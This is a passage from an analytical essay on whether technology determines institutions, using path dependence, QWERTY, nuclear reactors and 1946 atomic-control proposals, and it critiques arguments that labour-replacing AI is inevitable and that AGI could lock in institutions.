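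The difference came from the union at Kongsberg, which had hired its own computing researchers, won a formal say over new technology and appointed a shop steward to scrutinise each new system. Noble admits that the factory was unusual even in Norway. He visited in 1978, seven years after the union began this work, so he could show that the arrangement could work but not that it would survive decades of competition.

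MacKenzie cites William Lazonick's research on the self-acting mule, an automatic spinning machine. Its promoters in the 1830s expected it to bring independent-minded workers under control. But in Lancashire, the men who had run the older machines kept their position, built a strong union and protected their wages. Mill owners in New England later adopted a different technology, ring spinning, hoping to curb the workers who ran the mules.

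### Grain and the first states

The best evidence for determinism concerns a much older technology, farming. Most textbooks explain the first states by a food surplus: farmers produced more than they needed, and the rest supported rulers, priests and soldiers. Cohen likewise traced the first social classes to a surplus.

In *The Origin of the State*, Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali (2022) argue that the rise of a state depends on whether someone else can take farmers' food, which varies by crop. Producing more isn't enough, because farmers may have more children and eat the surplus. Wheat, rice and maize ripen at a predictable time, and the dry grain keeps for years, so a tax collector knows when to come and can store what he takes. Cassava, a starchy root, is harder to tax because farmers can leave it in the ground for months until they want it, and it starts to rot within days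 of being dug up.

Cassava's weight makes the difference larger. A soldier who eats 2,500 kilocalories a day needs about 270 kilograms of wheat a year, or about 570 kilograms of fresh cassava. A ruler who fed soldiers on cassava would have to move about twice the weight, in small loads, all year round.

The three economists tested the idea with the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a database in which the anthropologist George Murdock and others coded more than 1,200 societies, mostly as they were before industrialisation. It records how many levels of political authority each society had above the local community, from none to four. Societies that grew mainly cereals had more levels. But this could be because states make people grow grain, since grain is easy to tax.

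The researchers dealt with this by using soil and climate, which rulers could not choose. For each place, they took estimates of the calories per hectare that different crops could yield under traditional farming, and calculated the advantage of the best cereal over the best root or tuber. They used this advantage to predict how much each society would rely on cereals, then tested whether societies with higher predicted reliance had more levels of authority. This technique, which economists call instrumental variables, removes the influence of rulers on the choice of crop.

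Relying on cereals added roughly one level of authority on Murdock's scale, about the difference between a large chiefdom and a small state. The overall productivity of the land had no similar effect once the researchers took cereals into account. They found the same pattern over time when they studied the exchange of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. States tended to develop further in territories where the new crops increased the advantage of cereals, and higher productivity alone again made little difference.

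The method assumes that soil and climate affect government only through the choice of crop. This may not be quite true, because land that suits wheat may also be healthier, or easier for an army to cross. The researchers controlled for many geographical differences, but they could not rule out every other one. People can also change how storable a crop is. The Incas freeze-dried potatoes in the cold, dry air of the Andes and kept them in state storehouses along with maize. That fits the theory, since freeze-drying made the potatoes easy to tax, but the crop itself mattered less there than what people had learned to do with it.

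Even with these doubts, the study is much better evidence than a single story about the stirrup. It covers hundreds of societies and compares two explanations directly, and its results could easily have favoured productivity. It supports the shaping claim, because a physical property of a technology helps to explain a major institution. But it counts against Cohen's version, because if two societies had equal productive power by his measure, the one that lived on grain would still be more likely to have a state.

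The study does not address what kind of state a society develops. Egypt under the pharaohs and democratic Athens both lived on grain, but they had very different governments. Murdock's scale counts levels of authority and, like the Seshat data, has little information on who held power.

### Broad types and details

The usual compromise is that technology determines the broad type of institution and politics determines the details. Much of this evidence fits that view. Growing grain made some kind of state more likely but did not determine its form of government. Rulers who relied on expensive cavalry needed some way to pay horsemen, and the Franks and Ottomans found different ones. Making complex aircraft parts required mathematical programming, but a union could still win its members the right to change the programs.

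Europe after the Black Death is harder to reconcile with the view that technology determines the type of institution but not its details. Similar farming techniques supported both serfs and free peasants there for about three centuries, and whether the people who work the land are free is hardly a detail. If a determinist calls the difference a detail because it eventually disappeared, no evidence could count against the view. A determinist has to decide what counts as a detail before looking at the outcome.

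The historical record is also biased in both directions. MacKenzie points out that people who have chosen a design have an interest in calling it technically necessary, and that engineers can get so used to one way of doing things that they no longer see others. Rejected designs therefore tend to be forgotten, and few people would remember record-playback if Noble had not tracked down its inventors. But historians who want to show that politics matters tend to study places that diverged, like Lynn and Kongsberg, and have little reason to write about two factories that ran the same machines in the same way. The cereals study is the only one of the four that avoids this second bias, because its societies were not picked one by one, and it also found the clearest effect of technology.

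## Can early decisions settle what a technology leaves open?

If a technology leaves several institutions possible, something else has to select one and keep it in place. Brenner argues that class power did this in medieval Europe. Economists offer a more general explanation, path dependence, in which early events steer a process into an outcome that later becomes hard to leave. Path dependence gives the contingency view its own mechanism and predicts when small events should matter and when they should cancel out.

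### Increasing returns

The economist Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Neither side is better at first, but each becomes safer as more drivers use it. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else joins it. An event as small as a dog running into the road on the first morning could give one side that lead. An observer who knew all the drivers' preferences could predict that they would end up on the same side, but not which side.

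An option has increasing returns if it becomes more attractive as more people choose it. In Arthur's formal model, two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive in random order, and half of the buyers naturally prefer A. Each buyer chooses once and gets

> value of A = *a* + *r* × (number who have already chosen A)
>
> value of B = *b* + *r* × (number who have already chosen B)

Suppose people who prefer technology A initially value it at 10 and technology B at 7.5, and people who prefer B have the opposite values. Each purchase of a technology then adds 1 to its value for later buyers. At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead rises or falls by one at random with each purchase. Once A is three ahead, even people who prefer B get more from A, because 7.5 + 3 is more than 10. From then on, everyone buys A. If B gets three ahead first, everyone buys B instead. On average,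 one technology gets three ahead after only nine buyers.

Merit still matters in the model. If B had to be six ahead to win over the people who prefer A, and nothing else changed, A would win two times out of three. A soft determinist and a contingency theorist could both accept this result, since the technologies' properties set the odds and chance decides which one wins.

Policy can change the outcome much more easily before lock-in than after it. A small subsidy for B might decide the contest while A is one ahead. When A is a hundred ahead, a person who prefers B needs a subsidy of 97.5 to buy it.

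With diminishing returns, early accidents cancel out. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as builders use up the best dam sites, so later buyers turn to less popular alternatives. Arthur also assumes that no company owns either technology and that buyers ignore the future. A company that owned B could sell it at a loss until B caught up. If the benefits of popularity level off, A and B can both survive.

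A path-dependent outcome need not be bad. Arthur shows that a market can lock in the worse technology, but on the island left and right are equally good. The contingency view requires only that another outcome was possible and would have lasted.

### An urn worked by hand

An urn scheme named after the mathematician George Pólya shows how a process can settle down without its outcome being fixed in advance. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball without looking, puts it back, adds another of the same colour, and repeats the process.

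If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of drawing red again is 2/3. Three draws can produce two reds and one blue in three different orders.

- Red, red, blue: 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12
- Red, blue, red: 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12
- Blue, red, red: 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12

The sequences with two reds have a combined chance of 1/4. Three reds also have a chance of 1/4 (1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4), and so do one red and no reds, each taken separately. However long we continue, every possible number of reds is equally likely.

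| Draws so far | Balls in the urn | Possible number of red balls | Chance of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 or 2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 5 | 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 1/4 |
| 98 | 100 | any number from 1 to 99 | 1/99 |

At the start, a final share of 5 percent red is as likely as 50 percent or 95 percent. Yet in any one urn the share soon stops moving much, because each new ball is a smaller part of the total. If a share *p* of the *N* balls is red, the standard deviation of red's eventual share is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*N* + 1)). That is about 14 percentage points when seven of ten balls are red, but only about 1.4 when 700 of 1,000 are. Someone who looked at the urn only after the thousandth ball could easily conclude, mistakenly, that a law fixes red's share at 70 percent.

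Both colours survive in Pólya's urn, where the chance of drawing red equals red's share, whereas one technology takes the whole market in Arthur's example because popularity attracts new adopters more strongly. The economic historian Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, cites a theorem by Arthur and colleagues that with stronger, unbounded increasing returns, one colour's share eventually approaches 100 percent. So we should expect a stable mixture of AI statutes if countries copied them in proportion to how common each was, but a single standard if trade made the most common statute much more attractive than its share alone would suggest.

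### Momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes described another source of persistence, technological momentum. *Momentum*, an essay on his theory, explains that he studied large systems, such as electricity supply and the airline industry, which combine people and devices. As a system grows, its owners invest in equipment that has no other use. Engineers spend careers learning to run it, colleges train their successors, and suppliers and regulators organise their own work around it. All of these groups then have something to lose if the system changes.

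Unlike the winning colour in an urn, a system with momentum has people who defend it. It also doesn't have to start by accident, since people may build a system for excellent reasons and keep it after those reasons no longer apply.

Lock-in and momentum also have different remedies. In 1967 Sweden moved all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in one night. Each driver had kept left mainly because the others did, so a government that could move everyone together could break the lock-in. Replacing a power system means writing off investments and skills, and the people who have them will resist. But momentum can weaken as equipment wears out and staff retire.

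*From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) compares electricity supply in London and Chicago early in the twentieth century. Chicago had a single system fed by a few large power stations. Greater London had 65 utilities, 70 generating stations and ten different frequencies, and its electricity was expensive. British engineers and equipment were as good as anyone's. Hughes traces the difference to Acts of Parliament, beginning in 1882, that protected local governments' control over supply within boundaries that were sometimes medieval.

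In his 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe used British electricity as an example of competition overriding a political preference, because the local systems lasted only until they became too expensive. In 1926, Parliament created a board to build a national grid. The physical networks of Britain and the United States therefore became more alike, but their ownership still differed. Britain nationalised its industry in 1948 and kept it publicly owned for over forty years, while private companies continued to supply most Americans.

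### The keyboard

David made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes developed it around 1870 for a typewriter whose typebars jammed when neighbouring ones rose in quick succession. At the start of the 1880s, Americans owned only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals that could not jam in this way were appearing. Yet by about 1905 the main makers of those rivals were offering QWERTY too.

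David's explanation is touch typing, which teachers first developed for QWERTY. Typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, and offices wanted machines that most typists could use. Manufacturers could change the keys cheaply, but typists could not easily learn a new layout. David concluded that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system", citing wartime US Navy tests of a layout patented by August Dvorak. According to the Navy, retraining a typist on Dvorak's layout paid for itself within ten days.

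In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Their shorter magazine version, *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), challenges a Navy study that favored the Dvorak keyboard. In that study, fourteen typists who switched to Dvorak improved by 75 percent, while eighteen who had extra QWERTY training improved by 28 percent. But the Navy measured the two groups differently. For the QWERTY group, it averaged the first four tests and the last four, and averaging the first four was enough to cut the measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, was also the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies and reportedly ran the experiment himself.

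A government test in the 1950s favored QWERTY instead. Ten typists needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on Dvorak. With further training, they improved more slowly than ten matched typists who had stayed with QWERTY. That is good evidence against retraining an office, though the groups were tiny. It is weaker evidence about which layout a beginner should learn, and it does not refute David, who thought the cost of retraining had locked QWERTY in. Liebowitz and Margolis also point out that computer users can switch layouts for almost nothing, "not counting retraining", but that leaves out the cost David had in mind.

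Sholes's design was also better than its reputation. Kay, in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, counted how often typing *A Tale of Two Cities* on an 1896 Remington would have required two neighbouring typebars in succession. With QWERTY it would have happened 158 times, or about once in 860 words, compared with 5,099 times with Dvorak's layout and 9,649 times with an alphabetical one. Kay concludes that QWERTY succeeded on technical merit.

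That explains QWERTY's early success, but not why it survives on modern keyboards, which have no typebars. Arthur had already said that the most common real case of lock-in fits none of his models. In that case, people adopt a technology because it suits the conditions, and by the time the conditions change, everything around it has adapted to it. QWERTY seems to be an example, because typists were already trained to use it. Kay's other cases fit too. French and German typewriter makers rearranged a few keys to prevent jams in their own languages, and French and German computers still have different keyboards.

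So David was probably right that history explains the layout, but probably wrong, or at least unsupported, about how much worse off it leaves us. Lock-in to something much worse may be rare. Jane Takes on History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for it in laboratory markets and found no examples. People in a laboratory, however, have no years of training to lose. Dafoe likewise thinks that many claims of path dependence are overstated, because the path taken usually had lower costs or greater benefits from the start.

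### Reactors

Nuclear power is a bigger test. More than four-fifths of the world's nuclear capacity is in light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Other designs use gas for cooling, or heavy water, which contains a rarer form of hydrogen. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* reports that gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the early years. It credits a 1990 study by the economist Robin Cowan with showing that light water prevailed for largely non-technical reasons.

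In Cowan's account, the United States Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines and chose a light-water design. The first American commercial-scale nuclear power station, which opened at Shippingport in 1957, adapted a naval design because the federal government wanted a civilian plant quickly. American subsidies then helped sell light-water reactors in Europe. In the 1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete plants at fixed prices and took heavy losses. Each plant gave their engineers experience that builders of other designs lacked. France abandoned its own gas-cooled design in 1969.

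A navy, a government and two companies made these large decisions deliberately, so "historical accident" is a poor name for them. They were accidental only in that they had little to do with finding the best way to generate electricity.

Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) goes further and says that light-water reactors blocked designs that were both safer and more economical. That claim is hard to verify because nobody built the alternatives in comparable numbers, and Britain's alternative, the advanced gas-cooled reactor, ran badly late and over budget. Lock-in was also incomplete, since Canada stayed with heavy-water reactors, which still supply about half of Ontario's electricity.

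The choice of reactor affected who could control nuclear materials. Light-water reactors need enriched uranium, which most buyers in the 1960s could get only from the United States, on American conditions. Heavy-water reactors can run on natural uranium. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a heavy-water research reactor that Canada had supplied.

### Who would own the atom?

In 1946 governments seriously discussed putting atomic energy under international ownership. Dean Acheson, the US under secretary of state, chaired a committee on the subject. Its consultants, led by David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, argued in a March report that a ban on bombs policed by inspectors would fail. Much of the process of making nuclear fuel is the same for a power station as for a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge the intentions of the governments that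 owned the plants. The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. For anyone else, opening a mine or an enrichment plant would itself be a violation.

President Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to present a revised version to the United Nations in June. Baruch added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic bombs and destroying existing ones before setting up controls. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet consent.

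This could arguably have gone differently. The only country with atomic bombs had just nine or so and had offered to give them up. The veto clause, which the consultants had not asked for, gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse. International ownership was also workable. Since the Euratom treaty of 1957, the European Atomic Energy Community has formally owned its members' civil plutonium and enriched uranium.

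But Euratom's members were allies. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and the first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, five days before the vote. Baruch's plan would have required him to let foreigners own mines and run plants inside a closed police state while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's proposed sequence would have required Washington to disarm with no means of checking whether the Soviet programme had stopped. In August 1946 Congress had passed a law that ended the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain, so the Senate was unlikely to ratify anything bolder. A more tactful envoy than Baruch would have faced the same obstacles.

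International ownership in 1946 therefore looks very unlikely, mainly because of rivalry. This supports Dafoe's theory more than it supports any claim about the physics of uranium. Even if nuclear plants favour centralised authority, that authority could have been national or international.

Rivalry still left governments choices about how to control nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects plants that governments or their companies own, which is close to what the consultants had said would fail. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In March 1963, when four countries had the bomb, President Kennedy warned that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have it in the 1970s. In 1975 six countries had it, and a seventh, India, had tested a device the year before,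 compared with nine countries that have it today.

Kennedy was describing a danger he wanted to prevent, so comparing his figure with the outcome exaggerates what the treaty achieved. Many countries that signed had little interest in a bomb or relied on American protection. South Korea and Taiwan stopped their programmes largely under American pressure. Inspectors also missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Still, several countries that could have built bombs decided against it, and South Africa dismantled the six it had. A determinist who predicted in 1963 that every capable state would arm itself would have been badly wrong.

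The treaty also contains a clear case of path dependence. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China had first done so a little over two years before that date, and India did so more than seven years after it. Any amendment needs the consent of all five recognised states, so a cut-off that negotiators chose in the 1960s still determines which rights each state has.

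### Could AI make early choices last?

Even so, the treaty is less than sixty years old, and few institutions survive for many centuries. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove the usual causes of change. Institutions now change because rulers die, their successors want different things, and nobody can write instructions that reliably bind later officials. MacAskill considers a dominant state that wants to preserve its constitution and has AGI, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The state could train an AGI to enforce the constitution, put it in charge of military and police systems, and store copies in many places. As later versions learned and changed, officials could reload the original to check whether those versions still followed the constitution.

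MacAskill answers the objection that history has always been in flux by comparing history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest. He expects that about a third of the variance in how good the future might be will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

A government could secure permanent control in stages, using ten secure years to secure the next twenty, then the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing control falls. If the risk stays at 10 percent per period, a regime has only a 35 percent chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years in total. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves each period, the regime has about an 81 percent chance of lasting indefinitely. Past regimes give little reason to expect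 the risk to keep halving, so the argument depends on AI changing that.

Competition is another obstacle. A state that froze its institutions could fall behind its rivals, as Tokugawa Japan did. MacAskill accepts this, and his argument relies on either a single dominant power or technology that makes defence much easier than attack. He also suggests that rival states could have AGIs enforce a treaty, if each side could verify what the other's systems would do. Neither side could check on the other in this way in 1946 before taking a risk, and reliable verification would remove part of that deadlock. But a government would still have to let its rival examine the systems that run its army.

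Early decisions can also have lasting influence that is hard to predict. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may have shaped the very long run, because their liberal values have survived in modified form for 250 years. Their constitution also protected slavery, which ended after a civil war. Someone reading it in 1790 could not have known which parts would last.

MacAskill compares reloading the original AGI to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. In 1791, less than three years after its ratification, the two men disagreed about whether it allowed Congress to charter a national bank. An AGI could answer such questions consistently for centuries, but its answers might come from accidents of its training that the constitution's writers never chose.

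## Will the same AI be built whatever anyone decides?

If early decisions can lock in a keyboard layout or a reactor design, they might also settle what kind of AI people build. Barnett and colleagues, who founded the automation company Mechanize, deny this. Their October 2025 essay is the strongest recent statement of the autonomy claim. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. They argue that we will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever we choose now.

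Their argument has four steps.

1. Inventors often make the same discovery independently, soon after it becomes possible.
2. Civilisations that had no contact with each other arrived at the same basic technologies, which suggests that a problem often has only one efficient solution.
3. Attempts to hold back a technology fail if it offers a quick, overwhelming advantage and has no good substitute.
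4. AI that replaces workers will be far more competitive than AI that assists them, so someone will build it.

Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay such a technology or regulate its use, and insist only that nobody can forgo it altogether. This is much easier to defend than the comparison with a stream, but it gives their opponents most of what they want. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, called for delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. Its researchers accept that people can't prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The two groups therefore agree that the technology will arrive. They disagree about nearly everything a government could do in the meantime, and fourteen years might be long enough to learn how to control it.

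Mechanize also sells the automation its founders call inevitable, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. That is a good reason to check their argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it. Drago objects that people who really thought their cause inevitable wouldn't need to recruit. That objection repeats the mistake in the Idle Argument, since automation might be inevitable because companies like Mechanize will always find willing engineers. But the founders also invite readers to hasten automation, which makes sense only if its timing depends on what people do.

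### Would someone else have invented it?

Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on different sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues add that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model two years later.

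Such examples show that independent discovery happens, but not how often. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure it. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 63 percent said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career. Only 1.2 percent said it had already happened on their current project, which implies a risk of about 2.5 percent per project. The figure was 2.9 percent for protein models, which structural biologists register before publishing, and about 0.02 percent for American patents.

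Clancy uses these figures to estimate what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea and nobody heard about it.

| Chance per year that someone else publishes the idea | Chance that nobody has done so after 20 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 2% | 67% |
| 3% | 54% |
| 10% | 12% |

The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, when it may rise or fall. Still, it suggests that if the inventor of an idea had missed it, usually nobody else would have found it soon. The Cold War offers some evidence for this, because American and Soviet mathematicians worked partly in isolation. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years before he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on similar problems.

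The most fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. When people can see in advance that an idea will be important, it attracts more work. In structural biology, the most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that the broad outline of human knowledge is fairly robust but the details are not.

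Several companies are now spending enormous sums to build advanced AI, and if one of them closed tomorrow, the others would probably reach similar systems soon. The technology's importance was much less obvious in 1990. Maas, a researcher on AI governance, points to Sara Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery", in which the chips that happen to exist make some lines of research easier to pursue than others. This may have delayed neural networks, the basis of today's models, by decades. A company built GPT-4 soon after the necessary computing power became available, but that doesn't show that the chips had to arrive when they did.

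Drago points to later decisions that could have gone differently. Google published the design behind modern language models instead of keeping it secret. Donors pledged a billion dollars to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, without expecting a return. OpenAI released ChatGPT although most people there did not expect it to succeed. Drago thinks such choices brought general intelligence decades closer. Decades seems too much, since other groups were already training language models, but a difference of several years is plausible.

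Simultaneous invention also shows that it is hard for one inventor to stop a technology, but it is little evidence of what all the possible inventors could do under a common rule. By 1973, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had worked out how strangers could exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, but they kept it secret. Researchers at Stanford published the same basic idea in 1976, so GCHQ's secrecy delayed the technology by about three years. Similarly, if Hall had given up on aluminium, Héroult would have carried on, but a ban that both their countries enforced would have affected both men.

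One person can matter much more to how people use a technology. On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning systems reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and did not report an attack. His superiors might have doubted the warning too, so we can't be sure that he prevented a war. But the technology did not determine his judgement, and a different one could have had enormous consequences.

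### Wheels without carts

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigated farmland, streets laid out in grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues take this as evidence that societies have little freedom in how they develop.

The comparison leaves out differences between societies. Drago observes that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. Big Think gives the usual explanation, that the Americas had no animals strong enough to pull a cart. Drago replies that people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows themselves. Both points seem right, because a lack of oxen explains why there were no wagons but not why there were no wheelbarrows. Europeans had carts for thousands of years but apparently no wheelbarrows until the Middle Ages, roughly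 a thousand years after people in China were using them.

Writing is a more important exception, since Barnett and colleagues list it among the inventions that separate civilisations converged on. Some of the largest empires in the Americas had no written language, according to the Field Museum (2022). In Mesoamerica before the Spanish conquest, larger societies did not reliably have more elaborate writing, mathematics or calendars than smaller ones. The Incas solved the same problem differently, by keeping their accounts on knotted cords, and this worked well enough to run an empire.

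A determinist might reply that these societies were not technological in the relevant sense. Maas argues in *No True Scotland* that nobody has a principled way of drawing this line. If a civilisation is defined as a society with monuments, roads and a standing army, it is circular to say that all civilisations developed them. A determinist could instead count only the technologies that led to the Industrial Revolution, but historians disagree about whether coal, printing, population or a culture of improvement was decisive, so it is unclear which technologies those were.

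The historical record is also skewed toward what survived, so people who judge past societies by their ruins will miss many of the alternatives. In the second century, the Kushan empire built wooden towers between 400 and 700 feet high in what is now Peshawar. They were taller than almost anything in Rome, but lightning burned them down. Barnett and colleagues could hardly exclude premodern cases, since their own main example is the Aztecs.

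A better reason to be careful about applying these cases to AI is that AI developers do not work in isolation from each other, as Aztec and Spanish builders did. They read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and train on similar chips. An idea can spread once one of them has it. This makes them more likely to build similar systems, but that similarity is then weak evidence that each would have found the same design alone.

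Kevin Kelly, on the blog The Technium, writes that an invention can be inevitable in two senses: somebody is bound to build it at least once, as with almost any possible gadget, or people are bound to adopt it widely. Picture phones existed for decades before many people wanted one. The claim that AI will replace human labour is about adoption, so it does not follow from somebody building a capable agent.

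Clancy's *Are Technologies Inevitable?* argues that policy can probably have a big effect on the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major paradigms tend to appear eventually. This fits the evidence better than the stream metaphor does. For AI, the order and details include whether defences are ready before the attacks they are meant to stop, and whether developers can tell what a system is trying to do before they give it control of anything important.

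### Is replacing the worker always cheaper?

Barnett and colleagues illustrate their last step with the example of cleaning rooms. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in each room, but a thousand humanoid robots could clean a thousand rooms without any workers.

Whether robots would do it more cheaply depends on hourly costs and the time each room takes. Suppose a cleaner earns $24 an hour and, with good tools, needs 15 minutes for a room. The labour costs $6. A robot that costs $10 an hour and takes a full hour is more expensive. If its cost falls to $4 an hour, the robot is cheaper unless better tools get the cleaner's time below ten minutes. Robots can keep getting cheaper, while a human cleaner always needs some paid time for each room. This is the argument's main strength, although wages might also fall if automation left many people looking for work.

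But a cost advantage does not determine when people adopt a technology. Driverless metro trains have run in Lille since 1983, yet most of the world's metros still employ drivers. Rebuilding an old line is expensive, and unions and safety rules slow the change. A law can also require a human judge or nurse whatever the alternative costs. Barnett and colleagues answer that a nation that chooses not to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind. That is plausible for a country that refuses AI throughout its economy, but one that keeps people in a few occupations gives up much less growth and could probably keep doing so for a long time.

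Governments can also change which technology is cheapest. Drago's main example is renewable energy, which could not compete with fossil fuels until subsidies and investment sustained it long enough for its costs to fall. Renewables now produce about a third of the world's electricity. Subsidies for AI tools that assist workers might similarly make those tools competitive in jobs that agents would otherwise take over. Drago thinks this has to happen soon, because the market for such tools depends on ordinary people having wages to spend.

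Solar panels gave buyers an alternative to coal, but the world still burned a record amount of coal in 2024. Similarly, subsidised tools would not by themselves stop anyone from building agents that replace workers. The tools would also have to stay ahead of those agents, whereas solar power only had to overtake a mature technology.

Drago's other lever is talent. Few people can advance frontier AI, and Meta reportedly offered one of them more than a billion dollars, so these researchers could steer the field by choosing what to work on. This lever has been getting weaker. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it historically did, with perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up due to AI itself. The project's forecasters expect that, without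 a deliberate slowdown, a company will be able to replace all its human researchers in 2027. After that, a researcher who refused to take part would have little effect.

### Cloning, encryption and abandoned projects

Nobody is known to have cloned a human being, although scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Barnett and colleagues treat human cloning as an apparent exception to their third step. They reply that cloning would take many decades to give a country any competitive advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one generation.

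This reply is fair and could have gone further. Scientists did not clone monkeys by Dolly's method until 2017, and most attempts still failed, so it is doubtful that anyone could have cloned people safely. Cloning therefore shows that bans can hold when few people want the product and the benefits are remote. AI companies, by contrast, earn money from a new model within weeks. But even on this account, the world has gone without a technology for a generation, and a delay that long would more than satisfy most people who want to slow AI down.

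Barnett and colleagues' encryption example is weaker than it looks. In 1993 the United States government promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while letting officials with legal authority obtain the key. Hardly anyone bought it, and the government gave up within a few years. The government also treated strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export, but the software spread over the internet. Barnett and colleagues say that the government prosecuted developers, but in the best-known case it investigated Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, for three years and never brought charges.

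These controls failed partly because anyone could copy the software for free, and partly because American companies were losing foreign sales and lobbied against them. The government was also trying to keep its access to messages rather than eliminate encryption. The case is good evidence that a state cannot recall software once it has spread, which matters for open-weight models. It is weaker evidence about training a new frontier model, because that takes vast numbers of specialised chips, whereas PGP ran on a home computer.

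Other controls lasted much longer. China kept the methods of silk production from spreading west for centuries, even though anyone who copied them could have made a fortune. Barnett and colleagues chose examples of controls that failed, so readers need some idea of how many successful ones they left out.

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, renounced or abandoned a technology. Maas's introduction to the project, *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), mentions radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet and dozens of cancelled nuclear-weapons programmes. In many of these cases, people at the time thought the technology was inevitable.

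Maas acknowledges that many of the cases need further study, and some will probably turn out not to be examples of restraint. Specialists no longer accept that the Tokugawa ban on firearms was a renunciation of the gun. Maas attributes the decline of the early electric car partly to the more masculine image of petrol cars, but the batteries of the time were also heavy and gave it a short range, and abandoning a technology because it works badly is not restraint.

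We cannot use the list to estimate how often restraint succeeds, because Maas searched for examples of it and has no matching list of failures. Restraint is also easy to undercount, since a cancelled proposal may survive only in a footnote, while everyone can see the weapons that states built. If only a quarter of the cases are valid, there are still 40 exceptions to the idea that people always build what looks useful.

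Maas recognises that few of these exceptions resemble AI. Projects were easier to abandon when the payoff was distant and they produced nothing profitable in the meantime. It also helped if one institution controlled the work. Several AI developers are competing, and they sell each model while building the next.

### A version that could turn out false

Drago's best objection is that Barnett and colleagues can explain away any counterexample to their third step. They say that people cannot forgo a technology that offers a quick, overwhelming advantage. But they can call the advantage overwhelming whenever a country builds the technology, and too small or too slow whenever nobody does. If the only measure of the advantage is whether anyone builds the technology, no historical case could prove them wrong.

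The claim can be repaired, because it already includes two things that people could check beforehand: how soon the benefits would arrive, and whether a substitute would do nearly as well. A testable version might be:

> Someone will build a technology and put it to wide use within ten years if developers in at least three rival countries could build it, no substitute comes close, and independent forecasters expect it to raise its first user's output by at least 10 percent within five years.

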